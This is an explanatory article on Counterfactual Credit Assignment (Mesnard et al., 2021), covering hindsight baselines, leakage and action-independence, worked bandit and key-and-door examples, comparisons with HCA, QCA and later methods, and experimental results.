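# Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning (Mesnard et al., 2021)

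## Skill, luck and the role of a baseline

Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA) is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* introduced the method in a November 2020 preprint. The paper was published in 2021 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Thirteen of its 14 authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the first two, Thomas Mesnard and Théophane Weber, contributed equally.

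The method scores an action by comparing the rewards that followed it with a forecast of those rewards. The forecast may use information from after the action, as long as that information gives no clue to which action the program chose.

Credit assignment has been Mesnard's main subject. His doctoral thesis at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris was *Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and Mesnard, Chen and colleagues returned to hard cases of the problem in *Quantile Credit Assignment* (2023).

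### Agents, returns and credit

The learning program, or agent, deals with its environment one step at a time. At step t the environment is in a state X_t, the agent takes an action A_t, and a reward R_t comes back, which is just a number. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. A run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's rule of behaviour is its policy, π, where π(a|x) is the probability of taking action a in state x. In current systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning consists of adjusting the network's parameters, θ. (Many textbooks, Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) among them, write s for the state where Mesnard and colleagues write X.)

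The agent often sees only part of its surroundings. In such cases, Mesnard and colleagues let X_t stand for the agent's history of observations, actions and rewards up to step t. "State" then means all the information available to the agent at that step.

The agent's aim is a high return. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

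G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Most of the paper's experiments set it to 0.99, which gives a reward a hundred steps away a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, the average over all possible episodes.

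A chess player might make forty moves and get a single result at the end, with no indication of which moves won the game. Marvin Minsky described this difficulty in 1961, and the field has called it the credit assignment problem ever since. Delay makes credit hard to assign, and so does noise, because a good result may owe little to anything the agent did. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Mesnard co-wrote, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define the task as working out, from a limited number of episodes, how much an action influences an outcome. They also concede that the field has no settled mathematical definition of credit. Researchers agree on the informal question, roughly "how much did this action contribute?", but they measure different things to answer it.

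Mesnard and colleagues treat separating skill from luck as the central problem. Luck covers all exogenous factors, meaning anything that affects the return but is not affected by the action being evaluated. An agent could try to separate the two by building a model of its environment and using it to work out what each action changes, but complex, partially observed environments are hard to model. CCA is model-free, so it learns directly from the episodes the agent has experienced.

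### REINFORCE and its baseline

The starting point for CCA is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters θ so that the expected return goes up. With a baseline, the formula is

∇E[G] = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π(A_t|X_t) (G_t − V(X_t)) ]

The E on the right stands for an average over episodes. In practice, the agent plays a batch of episodes, computes the sum inside the brackets for each, and averages the results. The sum has one term for each step of an episode, so every action contributes to the parameter update. The factor γ^t shrinks the terms from later steps, in keeping with the discounted objective.

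The score function, ∇log π(A_t|X_t), is a vector with one entry for each parameter of the network. It gives the direction to change the parameters to make the action just taken more probable in that state. REINFORCE has no direct information about the actions the agent did not take. Their probabilities change only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

The bracket at the end is a single number that sets how far to move in that direction, and whether to move forwards or backwards. G_t is the return from step t onwards, which leaves out earlier rewards because the action cannot have affected them. The baseline V(X_t) is the expected return from that state, E[G_t|X_t], and is usually the output of another trained network. The difference between G_t and V(X_t) is the advantage estimate. The action becomes more likely if the return was higher than expected, and less likely if it was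 lower. Without the baseline, an agent in a game where every score is positive would reinforce every action it took, including mistakes, though by different amounts.

Subtracting something from the return might seem to distort the gradient. It does not, so long as the subtracted quantity depends only on the state. Given X_t, the average contribution of the baseline is

V(X_t) Σ_a π(a|X_t) ∇log π(a|X_t) = V(X_t) Σ_a ∇π(a|X_t) = V(X_t) ∇1 = 0

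The first step uses the rule that π times the gradient of log π is the gradient of π. The second uses the fact that the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument doesn't require V to be a good forecast, so any function of the state would leave the expected gradient unchanged.

The gradient estimate from a single episode varies around the true gradient, and the higher this variance, the more episodes the agent must average to get a useful estimate. A baseline that forecasts the return well keeps the advantage estimates small, which usually keeps the variance low. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) shows that the expected return given some set of information has the smallest mean squared error of any forecast based on that information. So the obvious way to improve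 on V(X_t) is to give the forecast more information.

By convention, the baseline uses only information available up to step t. This caution is needed because the one-line proof moves V(X_t) outside the sum, which is possible only because V(X_t) is the same whichever action the agent picks. A quantity that changes with the action has to stay inside the sum, and then the terms generally no longer cancel. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the return itself would be a perfect forecast, but every advantage estimate would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

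Weber and colleagues state the rule for a safe baseline in causal terms, using a graph of the whole computation with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. The baseline for an action may use anything in the graph that does not descend from that action. Everything before step t, when the action is taken, qualifies. Each later state depends on the one before it, so all the states after step t descend from the action. The simple way to keep the baseline safe is therefore to use only information available up to the present, but this is cautious, because some of what the agent learns later does not depend on its action.

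### Ten apples and a door

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate the drawback of that caution with a football story. Alice, new in town, plays a poor game alongside a stranger, Megan, who turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Alice could not have known before the game how good Megan was, so a baseline limited to what she knew then would have put her chances of winning at even. Because the win exceeds that baseline, REINFORCE would make all of Alice's mistakes more likely.

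The paper's key-and-door task gives a numerical example of the same problem. The agent passes through three rooms. The first contains a key, and picking it up earns no reward. The second contains ten apples, each of which gives an immediate reward. The third contains a door that opens only if the agent has the key, and opening it earns a reward of 1. In the high-variance version, all ten apples in an episode have the same value, which is randomly set to either 1 or 10.

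Suppose an agent has learned to collect every apple but never picks up the key. Ignoring discounting, its return is 10 in a poor episode and 100 in a rich one. In the first room it cannot tell which kind of episode it is in, so the ordinary baseline there is the average, 55. If the agent does pick up the key once and then opens the door, its return is 11 in a poor episode or 101 in a rich one.

| Episode | Return | Advantage, baseline of 55 | Advantage, baseline using the apple value |
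|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, apples worth 10 | 101 | 46 | 1 |
| Key and door, apples worth 1 | 11 | −44 | 1 |
| No key, apples worth 10 | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| No key, apples worth 1 | 10 | −45 | 0 |

With the ordinary baseline, the sign of the advantage estimate depends entirely on the apples. Picking up the key in a poor episode gives an estimate of −44, while leaving it behind in a rich one gives 45. The key adds only 1 to the estimate, raising it from 45 to 46 in rich episodes and from −45 to −44 in poor ones, whereas the difference in apple value changes it by 90. A baseline that takes account of the apple value is 100 in rich episodes and 10 in poor ones, so subtracting it leaves 1 with the key and 0 without it.

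Both columns give the right answer on average. The mean of 46 and −44 is 1, and the mean of 45 and −45 is 0, so an agent with the ordinary baseline would eventually learn to take the key. To estimate how long that takes, suppose the agent takes the key one time in ten and a single parameter controls that probability through a logistic curve. The score function is then 0.9 when the agent takes the key and −0.1 when it does not. With the baseline of 55, an episode with the key pushes the parameter up by 41.4 if the apples are rich and down by 39.6 if they are poor, while an episode without it pushes the parameter up or down by 4.5. The average push is 0.09 in favour of the key, with a standard deviation of about 13.5, so the agent needs some 22,500 episodes before the average push is as large as its standard error.

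With the apple value in the baseline, the push is 0.9 when the agent takes the key and zero otherwise. The average is still 0.09, but the standard deviation falls to 0.27, so it takes only nine episodes to reach the same point. With no baseline, it would take about 57,000. The ordinary baseline helps by a factor of two or three, but it leaves nearly all of the noise because the noise comes from something the agent hasn't seen yet.

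Most of the difficulty here comes from the variance in the apples' rewards, not the delay between the key and the door. The low-variance version of the task has the same rooms and delay, but every apple is worth 1, and the ordinary baseline for this agent is 10. The advantage estimates are then 1 with the key and 0 without it, without using any information from later events. With discounting, the delay would somewhat reduce the value of the door's reward in either version.

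The arithmetic assumes an agent that never misses an apple. An agent that still misses some in the second room adds noise through its own mistakes, and those mistakes also count as luck when evaluating the decision to pick up the key. A better baseline also doesn't make the agent try the key in the first place. The estimate of 1 exists only for episodes in which the agent picked up the key, so an agent that never does so can't learn from it.

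A baseline can also use the wrong information about the future. Suppose it depended on whether the door opened but not on the apples. Episodes with an open door have an average return of 56, and the rest have an average of 55. Subtracting these averages gives advantage estimates of 45 and −45, whether or not the agent picked up the key. The baseline includes the one point that the key earned, so the average update to the parameter is exactly zero and the agent would never learn to pick up the key, however many episodes it played. The agent learns both the value of the apples and whether the door opens only after it leaves the first room, but picking up the key affects only the door.

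## When a baseline may use the future, and what makes it counterfactual

Consider a bandit, which is a problem with a single step, where the good action always gives a reward of 1 and the bad one always gives 0. If the baseline can depend on the action, its best forecast is 1 after the good action and 0 after the bad one. The advantage estimate is then always zero, because the baseline already includes the action's whole effect, as the door-based baseline did with the key.

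The hindsight feature Φ_t summarizes the episode and may include events after step t. The hindsight baseline, V(X_t, Φ_t), is the expected return given the state and this feature. In the bandit failure, Φ_t = A_t, which is an extreme form of leakage. Leakage occurs whenever the feature carries information about the action beyond what the state provides.

### Correcting for leakage

Suppose the agent in the bandit picks each action half the time, and the hindsight feature indicates the chosen action correctly four times out of five. The hindsight baseline is 0.8 when the feature indicates the good action and 0.2 when it indicates the bad one. If the probability of the good action is a logistic function of one parameter, the score function is 0.5 after the good action and −0.5 after the bad one, and the true gradient is 0.25.

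| Action | Hint | Share of episodes | Baseline | Advantage estimate | Weight | Advantage estimate with weighted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Good | Bad | 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 40% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Bad | Good | 10% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.5 | −2 |

Without the weights, the average update is 0.16, so leakage has removed 36% of the gradient. A more reliable hint would remove more.

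Theorem 1 of the CCA paper repairs this by multiplying the baseline by a weight, w_t:

∇E[G] = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π(A_t|X_t) (G_t − w_t V(X_t, Φ_t)) ], with w_t = π(A_t|X_t) / P(A_t|X_t, Φ_t)

The numerator is the probability of the action given the state alone, and the denominator is its probability given both the state and the hindsight feature. In the bandit, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 when the hint is right and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 when it is wrong. With these weights, the average update is again 0.25.

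The proof resembles the one for an ordinary baseline. For a given state and feature, V(X_t, Φ_t) is a constant, and the average of the factor multiplying it is

Σ_a P(a|X_t, Φ_t) ∇log π(a|X_t) π(a|X_t) / P(a|X_t, Φ_t) = Σ_a ∇π(a|X_t) = ∇1 = 0

The theorem allows any feature for which the weight is finite for every action. If the feature rules out an action that the policy could have chosen, that action's term drops out of the sum, and the remaining terms generally don't cancel. When Φ_t = A_t, only one term remains, so the weights cannot fix the original failure.

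The weights also add noise. In this bandit, an ordinary baseline of 0.5 gives an update of exactly 0.25 in every episode. With the weighted hindsight baseline, the update after the bad action is usually 0.0625 but sometimes 1. The standard deviation over all episodes is about 0.27, larger than the gradient. Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that the general estimator in Theorem 1 may have higher variance than ordinary REINFORCE.

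### Action-independence

Theorem 2 covers features that need no correction. It requires action-independence: once the state is known, the feature carries no information about the action, so P(a|X_t, Φ_t) = π(a|X_t). The weight is then 1, and the formula becomes

∇E[G] = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π(A_t|X_t) (G_t − V(X_t, Φ_t)) ]

CCA uses this policy gradient. The proof works for any function of the state and the feature, so if action-independence holds exactly, a badly trained value network makes the forecast worse but does not bias the gradient. If the feature leaks information about the action, the gradient can be biased even with a perfect value function, as in the bandit with the hint.

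The theorem also guarantees that the hindsight advantage estimate has no higher variance than the ordinary one. Because each baseline is an expected return given the information it uses, the two variances are

E[(G_t − V(X_t, Φ_t))²] = E[G_t²] − E[V(X_t, Φ_t)²]

E[(G_t − V(X_t))²] = E[G_t²] − E[V(X_t)²]

The ordinary baseline V(X_t) is the average of V(X_t, Φ_t) over the possible values of Φ_t. The average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so E[V(X_t, Φ_t)²] ≥ E[V(X_t)²], which gives the result. With the apple values from the key-and-door task, the two sides are 5,050 and 3,025. The paper's appendix reverses the inequality, but the theorem is correct.

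This variance argument holds whether or not the hindsight feature is independent of the action. A baseline that depends on the action can also make the advantage estimates very small, as in the bandit, where they were all zero. So low variance is not evidence that a hindsight feature is safe.

### Why the gradient can still get noisier

The guarantee covers the advantage estimate, but the agent learns from that estimate multiplied by the score function. The score function tends to be largest for actions the policy rarely takes, so noise after a rare action matters more. In an appendix, Mesnard and colleagues work out the effect for a single step. Compared with using the exact advantage, an unbiased advantage estimate Y_t adds this much variance to the gradient:

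E[ (∇log π(A_t|X_t))² Var(Y_t|X_t, A_t) | X_t ]

Mesnard et al. also derive an upper bound on this extra variance in terms of the variance of the advantage estimate. But lowering the bound does not always lower the extra variance itself.

*ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026), a paper on training language models, gives an example using the same two-armed bandit. Let p be the probability of the good action. With no baseline, the update is 1 − p after the good action and 0 after the bad one. With the exact value p as the baseline, the updates are (1 − p)² and p². The average update is p(1 − p) in both cases, but the variance is p(1 − p)³ without the baseline and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with it. Using the exact value as the baseline therefore increases the variance when p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.9, the variance rises from 0.0009 to 0.0576.

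Pan and colleagues compare an ordinary baseline with no baseline, but a hindsight baseline can have the same problem. Suppose the agent either takes a fair bet, winning or losing 1, or stays out. Either way, it then sees whether the bet won or lost. This result does not depend on the agent's choice, so it satisfies action-independence. The ordinary baseline is 0. If the agent bets with probability p, the hindsight baseline is p when the bet wins and −p when it loses.

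At p = 0.9, the hindsight baseline reduces the variance of the advantage estimate from 0.9 to 0.09, as Theorem 2 guarantees, but raises the variance of the gradient estimate from 0.009 to about 0.066. The crossover is again at p = 2/3. When the agent stays out, which is the rare action here, its return is always 0, so the baseline adds noise where there was none.

The trouble comes from luck that affects the return of one action and not the other. If luck adds the same amount to the return whatever the agent does, a perfect hindsight baseline removes that noise after every action, which also makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The apples in the key-and-door task are close to this case.

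### The relation to Hindsight Credit Assignment

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier method, HCA, that also uses the future in this way. Five of its authors, including Mesnard, later worked on CCA. An HCA agent learns to estimate which action it probably took, given what happened later. If an outcome makes an action look more likely than it was under the policy, the action probably helped cause that outcome.

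One version of HCA looks at future states. It multiplies each later reward by the probability of the action given the state where the reward arrived, divided by the action's probability under the policy. If the action had no bearing on reaching that state, the ratio is 1 and the reward drops out of the advantage. Another version looks at the return, and its advantage estimate is

(1 − π(A_t|X_t) / P(A_t|X_t, G_t)) G_t

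This is Theorem 1 with Φ_t = G_t, because the expected return given the return is the return itself. Applying Theorem 1 separately to each reward gives the version based on future states.

HCA therefore allows leakage and corrects for it with importance weights, while CCA is designed to remove the leakage so that it needs no weights. CCA also learns what to extract from the episode, whereas HCA uses a feature fixed in advance, either a future state or the return. Mesnard and colleagues conclude that neither method can be derived from the other, although both are special cases of Theorem 1.

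Using the return causes a problem when it reveals which action the agent took. In the bandit, only the good action can give a return of 1, so after that return the weight for the bad action is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. If the agent is equally likely to take either action, the return-based version of HCA gives an average update of 0.125, half the true gradient. Harutyunyan and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that every action remain possible given every return.

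### What would have happened

In everyday terms, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. It concerns a particular episode and keeps that episode's luck fixed, whereas the ordinary action value Q(X_t, a) is the expected return after taking action a, an average over all the ways the future could go.

Mesnard and colleagues make this precise with a structural causal model, a description of a system as deterministic functions of its inputs and of independent random variables. Here the return is a function of the state, the action and a set of random variables, ℰ, that the action does not affect. These variables include the chance element in the agent's own later choices. Given such a model and a recorded episode, computing a counterfactual takes three steps:

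1. Infer the likely values of ℰ from what happened.
2. Replace the action with another one.
3. Recompute the episode with the same values of ℰ.

This normally requires a model of the environment, which CCA does not have. Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the agent can do without one. If the feature is action-independent and the causal model is faithful, the expected return under a different action, given only the state and the feature, is

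Q(x, φ, a) = E[G_t | X_t = x, Φ_t = φ, A_t = a]

The right-hand side is an ordinary average that the agent can learn from recorded episodes. Faithfulness means that when two quantities are independent in the data, it is because a causal link is missing, not because two effects cancel. Under this assumption, the action cannot influence the feature. Given the state and feature, the action then provides no further information about ℰ, so averaging over episodes with action a uses the right distribution of ℰ.

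The result is conditional on Φ_t alone, not on the whole episode. In the football story, Φ_t might be Megan's skill. CCA could then estimate how a game with such a strong teammate would have gone if Alice had passed instead of shooting. A counterfactual about the actual game would also use evidence such as how the goalkeeper dealt with Alice's shot, but CCA has to leave that out because it would reveal that she shot.

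The agent could also use Q(x, φ, a) to update every action at once, including those it didn't take. Mesnard and colleagues derive this version of the policy gradient but leave testing it to future work. It is appealing because the value of an action may be easier to learn once the feature accounts for much of the luck, but errors in Q can bias the gradient even without leakage, because Q is no longer just a baseline.

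### A coin and a drug

The same data can fit different counterfactuals. Mesnard and colleagues use an example from Judea Pearl in which a player guesses the result of a fair coin toss. In one model, the player wins if the guess matches the coin. In another, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Someone who sees the guesses and the wins, but not the coin, cannot tell these models apart, because every guess wins half the time in both. Yet if a player who won had guessed differently, they would have lost in the first model and still won in the second.

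The coin also shows how much Theorem 4 relies on faithfulness. In the matching game, the guess affects the result, but the two are statistically independent because the coin is fair. The result therefore qualifies as an action-independent feature. Using it in the formula implies that a player who won would also have won with the other guess, which is false. The faithfulness assumption excludes this game, but nobody could tell from the data that it should be excluded. The policy gradient is still correct because the advantage estimate is always zero and neither guess is better than the other.

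A medical example shows how the choice of model can affect learning. Each patient has one of three equally common genetic types, A, B and C, which the doctor cannot observe. In the "no-harm" model, type A always recovers, type C never does, and type B recovers only with the drug. In the "mixed-effect" model, types A and B recover only with the drug, while type C recovers only without it. In both models, two-thirds of patients recover with the drug and one-third without it.

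Suppose half the patients get the drug. Recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0. For each patient, the doctor uses the model to estimate the outcome under the other choice, and subtracts that estimate from the actual outcome. The difference has a variance of 1/6 in the no-harm model and 1 in the mixed-effect model. For example, in the no-harm model, a patient who recovers with the drug is equally likely to be type A or B, and only one of those types would have recovered without it. The estimate is therefore 1/2, and so is the difference. In the mixed-effect model, a patient who recovers with the drug would not have recovered without it, so the estimate is 0 and the difference is 1.

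Both models give the same average benefit, 1/3, and lead to the same treatment decision. Mesnard and colleagues argue that an agent learning a policy should therefore prefer the model with less variance, even if its counterfactuals are wrong. With the sign reversed for untreated patients, the variance around the average benefit is 8/9 under the mixed-effect model and 1/18 under the other, so the doctor would need 16 times as many patients with the mixed-effect model to estimate the average benefit with the same precision. The argument applies to choosing a good policy and would not help someone find out whether the drug had harmed a particular patient.

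### Does CCA deserve the name?

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that CCA, HCA and similar methods only condition on hindsight and are not grounded in counterfactuals as causal theory defines them. Their method replays a recorded episode in a simulator with some actions changed and compares the new return with the original. It then divides the difference among the actions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors.

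Their criticism also covers COCOA, which Meulemans, Schug and colleagues introduced in *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* (2023). It compares how likely a reward is after the chosen action with how likely it is under the policy as a whole. In the drug example, recovery has a probability of 2/3 with the drug and 1/2 overall, so the drug's contribution is (2/3)/(1/2) − 1 = 1/3. This result depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same in both genetic models. CCA instead compares returns among episodes with the same hindsight feature.

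The criticism is partly right, because CCA does not infer the luck in a particular episode and then replay it. Under the conditions of Theorem 4, the action has no effect on the feature, so Q(x, φ, a) is the average return that action a would get, among episodes with the same state and feature, if actions were assigned at random. In Pearl's theory, this is the effect of an intervention on a group. It matches the counterfactual for an individual episode only if the feature captures all the luck that matters. But calling CCA "not grounded" goes too far, because Mesnard and colleagues define a structural causal model and prove when their estimate agrees with a counterfactual in it.

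The simulator-based method also depends on which causal model is chosen. Li and colleagues assume that chance events are independent across combinations of state and action, so the simulator draws new random events when a replay departs from the recorded episode. In the coin game, a player who changed a winning guess would then win half the time, which is a third answer that fits the same data.

The replay method can hold less luck fixed than CCA does. Suppose the key-and-door environment sets the value of the apples after the agent leaves the first room. If the agent picks up the key in a replay, the state is different, so the simulator would draw a new apple value. CCA could keep the original value fixed by using it as its feature. The replay method also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

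They tested their method against CCA and seven other credit assignment methods on a 100-step task that separates skill from luck. Without noise in the rewards, several of the older methods did as well or better. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the new method outperformed them all. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of structural counterfactuals, because the new method also uses a different learning algorithm and replays selected past episodes.

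For learning a policy, whether the baseline is called counterfactual matters less than whether it is independent of the action. Theorem 2 requires a feature that carries no information about the action, but it does not require a causal model. CCA has to learn this feature from experience.

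## Training the method, and how it performed

Mesnard and colleagues build CCA from four neural networks that learn together:

1. The agent network reads the observations in order, condenses them into X_t and computes the policy.
2. The hindsight network reads the episode backwards, from the last step to the first, and produces a feature Φ_t for every step.
3. The value network takes X_t and Φ_t and forecasts the return. Its output is the hindsight baseline V(X_t, Φ_t).
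4. The classifier takes the same two inputs and estimates how likely each action was. This estimate is h(a|X_t, Φ_t).

Each step needs its own feature because information that is safe for judging one action can be unsafe for judging another. In the key-and-door task, whether the door later opened can be included in the baseline for moving towards an apple, but not in the baseline for picking up the key.

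### One training step

The agent first plays a whole episode with its current policy. The hindsight network then works back through the episode, and training adjusts the networks to reduce four losses:

- The baseline loss, Σ_t (G_t − V(X_t, Φ_t))², is the squared error of the forecast. It trains the value network, the hindsight network and the part of the agent network that produces X_t. This loss makes Φ_t informative about the return.
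- The classifier loss, −Σ_t log h(A_t|X_t, Φ_t), is low when the classifier gives a high probability to the action the agent really took. It trains only the classifier.
- The independence loss, Σ_t Σ_a π(a|X_t) [log π(a|X_t) − log h(a|X_t, Φ_t)], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the classifier's estimate, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It trains only the hindsight network.
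- The policy loss, −Σ_t γ^t log π(A_t|X_t) (G_t − V(X_t, Φ_t)), gives the REINFORCE update with a hindsight baseline. It trains the agent network and treats the advantage estimate as a fixed number. A small extra term rewards the policy for staying random, so that the agent keeps exploring.

The classifier and the hindsight network are trained against each other. The classifier learns to predict the action from Φ_t, and the hindsight network learns to change Φ_t until the classifier's predictions are no better than the policy's own probabilities. Mesnard and colleagues took the idea from domain-adversarial training, in which a network learns features that don't reveal which dataset an example came from.

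In the two-armed bandit with a hint that is right 80% of the time, a well-trained classifier gives the two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the policy gives each 0.5. The independence loss is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22, and would be zero only if the hint were right 50% of the time.

Exact independence is hard to reach, so in their bandit experiments Mesnard and colleagues allowed an independence loss of up to a tenth of the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The algorithm raises the weight on the loss when the loss exceeds this limit and lowers the weight otherwise. In the two-armed bandit, the limit would allow a hint about which arm was chosen that is right 68% of the time, which would remove about 13% of the gradient.

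The independence loss can also be zero while the policy gradient is still biased, if Φ_t contains traces of the action that the classifier fails to detect. In the grid-world experiments, the classifier starts from the policy's probabilities and learns only a correction to them. The value network likewise adds a correction to an ordinary baseline. In the key-and-door experiments, the independence loss had a weight of 100 and the correction to the baseline had a weight of 0.05.

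An alternative is to fit a generative model with a hidden variable that is independent of the action, then infer that variable from what happened. Nota, Thomas and Da Silva (2021) call this approach posterior value functions. If the model and the inference are exact, the gradient stays unbiased whether a single random draw of the inferred variable is used as Φ_t or the baseline is averaged over many draws.

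### The noisy bandit

The simplest test has one step. The agent sees a number C between −10 and 10 and chooses a number A from the same range. Its reward is −(C − A)² plus random noise, so the best choice is A = C, which earns 0 on average. The agent then receives a feedback vector, which is the sum of separate contributions from C, A and the noise.

This feedback can mislead the agent. In a two-action version that Mesnard and colleagues analyse, one weighted sum of the feedback recovers only the noise, and another recovers the whole reward, including the action's share. The second gives the better forecast, so it has a lower baseline loss. But using it would make every advantage estimate close to zero, and the agent would treat the outcome as pure chance, which the paper compares to learned helplessness. The independence loss is meant to prevent this.

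Over six runs, the plain policy gradient performed much worse as the noise increased, while CCA was largely unaffected. But CCA's performance dropped at very low noise, which Mesnard and colleagues attribute to leakage. With almost no noise, the context and the action determine the reward, so the hindsight network can improve the forecast only by encoding information about the action. Reducing the weight on the independence loss made performance far worse.

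In a version with several agents, each has its own context and action, but all receive the sum of everyone's rewards. The other agents' choices take the place of the random noise. CCA learned faster than the plain policy gradient and reached higher rewards, but did not find the optimal policy.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) retested CCA on similar bandits. Their own method uses a counterfactual world model, a learned simulator that starts from what actually happened and predicts what would have happened under a different action with the same luck.

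The method, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), adds three alternative attempts to each real one and scores each of the four against the average return of the other three. RLOO, an older method, makes the same comparison, but the randomness is independent in each attempt.

Kim and colleagues added the noise u to the action instead of the reward, which makes the effect of luck harder to remove. The reward becomes σ² − (C − A − u)², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Expanding the square gives a term −u², which is the same for every action, and a term 2(C − A)u, which depends on the action A. A baseline that takes u as an input can remove −u² completely. It leaves some noise from 2(C − A)u, but this noise shrinks as the policy settles on one action.

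In six trials, CCA did better than REINFORCE and RLOO as the noise increased, but its results varied widely between runs. Kim and colleagues suspect that balancing the policy loss against the independence loss makes training unstable. RLB was faster and steadier when it had access to the true counterfactuals. It did best with a learned counterfactual model, which requires one real interaction instead of the four required for true counterfactuals.

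The comparison was closer in the multi-agent bandit. With true counterfactuals, RLB needs three extra simulations for each agent, so an update with ten agents takes 31 interactions, compared with one for CCA. CCA performed better when both methods used the same number of interactions. RLB beat CCA when it used a learned model's predictions instead of the extra simulations. The prediction is fairly easy here because the model only has to replace one agent's contribution to an observed total, whereas an ordinary world model has to predict what all the other agents will do.

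To get this advantage, Kim and colleagues had to train their bandit models on pairs of outcomes that shared the same luck, which normally takes a simulator. CCA doesn't need such pairs because it learns from ordinary episodes. In a game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, Kim and colleagues avoided the need for pairs by adapting a diffusion model trained on ordinary play. RLB with this model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for RLOO with an ordinary world model. The results for the game don't include CCA.

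They also prove that sharing luck between attempts helps when the luck common to all actions is large enough relative to the luck that affects actions differently. With four attempts, RLB always has lower variance than RLOO if the standard deviation of the common luck is at least 3.8 times that of the other. This fits the earlier fair-bet example, where luck affected only one of the two actions.

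### The key and the door

The key-and-door experiments compared CCA with two versions of HCA and with actor-critic, which here means REINFORCE with an ordinary learned baseline. Mesnard and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and reported the median.

When the value of the apples varied between episodes, actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. CCA learned the task quickly and consistently, whether its hindsight network was recurrent or used attention, which gives different weights to different steps. Both versions of HCA did worse than CCA. In a further test, widening the gap between the two apple values sharply reduced actor-critic's success but hardly affected CCA.

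When every apple was worth 1, actor-critic and CCA both solved the task perfectly. HCA had trouble with both the apples and the door. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that HCA suffers more from errors in its classifier, because it uses the classifier's probabilities directly in the policy gradient and has no guarantee of lower variance.

At the step where the agent was about to pick up the key, the hindsight network had learned to place most of its attention weight on the moments just after the agent collected an apple, when the apple's value became known, and very little on the moment when the agent opened the door. This is the right pattern for judging the decision to pick up the key, although low attention to the door opening does not prove that the feature is independent of the action.

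In *Quantile Credit Assignment* (QCA), Mesnard and colleagues replaced the learned feature with a luck level between 0 and 1. The agent estimates the distribution of returns for each action. If a return is better than 80% of the returns that usually follow the same action, its luck level is 0.8. The baseline is the average return at that luck level across all the actions the policy might have taken.

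Suppose an agent collects every apple and takes the key one time in ten. When it takes the key, a return of 101 is in the top half of its returns. When it doesn't, the returns in the top half are 100. The baseline is therefore 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, and the advantage estimate for taking the key is 0.9. In a poor episode, the return with the key is 11 and the baseline is 10.1, so the estimate is again 0.9. The method removes the noise that the apples add to the return without identifying their value.

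The luck level is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whichever action the agent takes, so it is independent of the action by construction and QCA needs no independence loss. However, QCA's gradient is unbiased only if the estimated distributions are exact. Matching returns by rank also amounts to choosing a causal model, which in the drug example is the no-harm model.

A second version, hindsight QCA, estimates the luck level from later events as well as the return. Mesnard and colleagues compared both versions with CCA over 20 seeds. In the first task, an apple could be worth as little as −8 or as much as 8.2, and averaged 0.1. The plain policy gradient did not learn to open the door within 300 million steps. Hindsight QCA matched CCA, with much less variation between seeds. Its designers also found CCA harder to tune.

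Another variant replaced the apples with a random reward (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at every step in the middle room. Neither CCA nor the plain policy gradient learned to open the door in the 150 million steps plotted, while both versions of QCA solved the task quickly. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that the task was harder for CCA because it had to reconstruct the return, whereas QCA only had to learn the shape of a bell curve.

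But another result suggests that credit assignment doesn't explain the whole difference. An agent that learned the distribution of returns but used only its mean as a baseline also solved this variant. Its baseline contained no information about luck, so learning the distribution must have helped in some other way, perhaps by improving the network's internal representation. CCA's failure still shows that it can perform poorly when luck comes from many small random rewards instead of one value fixed for the whole episode.

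### Interleaved tasks

The third original experiment mixed several problems in one episode. In a query room, the agent chose between two coloured boxes, and a visual pattern showed which problem it faced. Later, in an answer room, it saw which box was correct and received a reward if it had chosen that one. Rooms from other problems could come in between, and the order changed from episode to episode.

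Mesnard and colleagues used up to six problems, with rewards of 80, 4, 100, 6, 2 and 10 for a correct choice. They called the problems worth 80 and 100 easy and the others hard, because the large rewards make it hard to detect the effect of a choice worth only 2 or 4. An ideal feature for judging one of these choices would contain the rewards from all the other problems in the episode.

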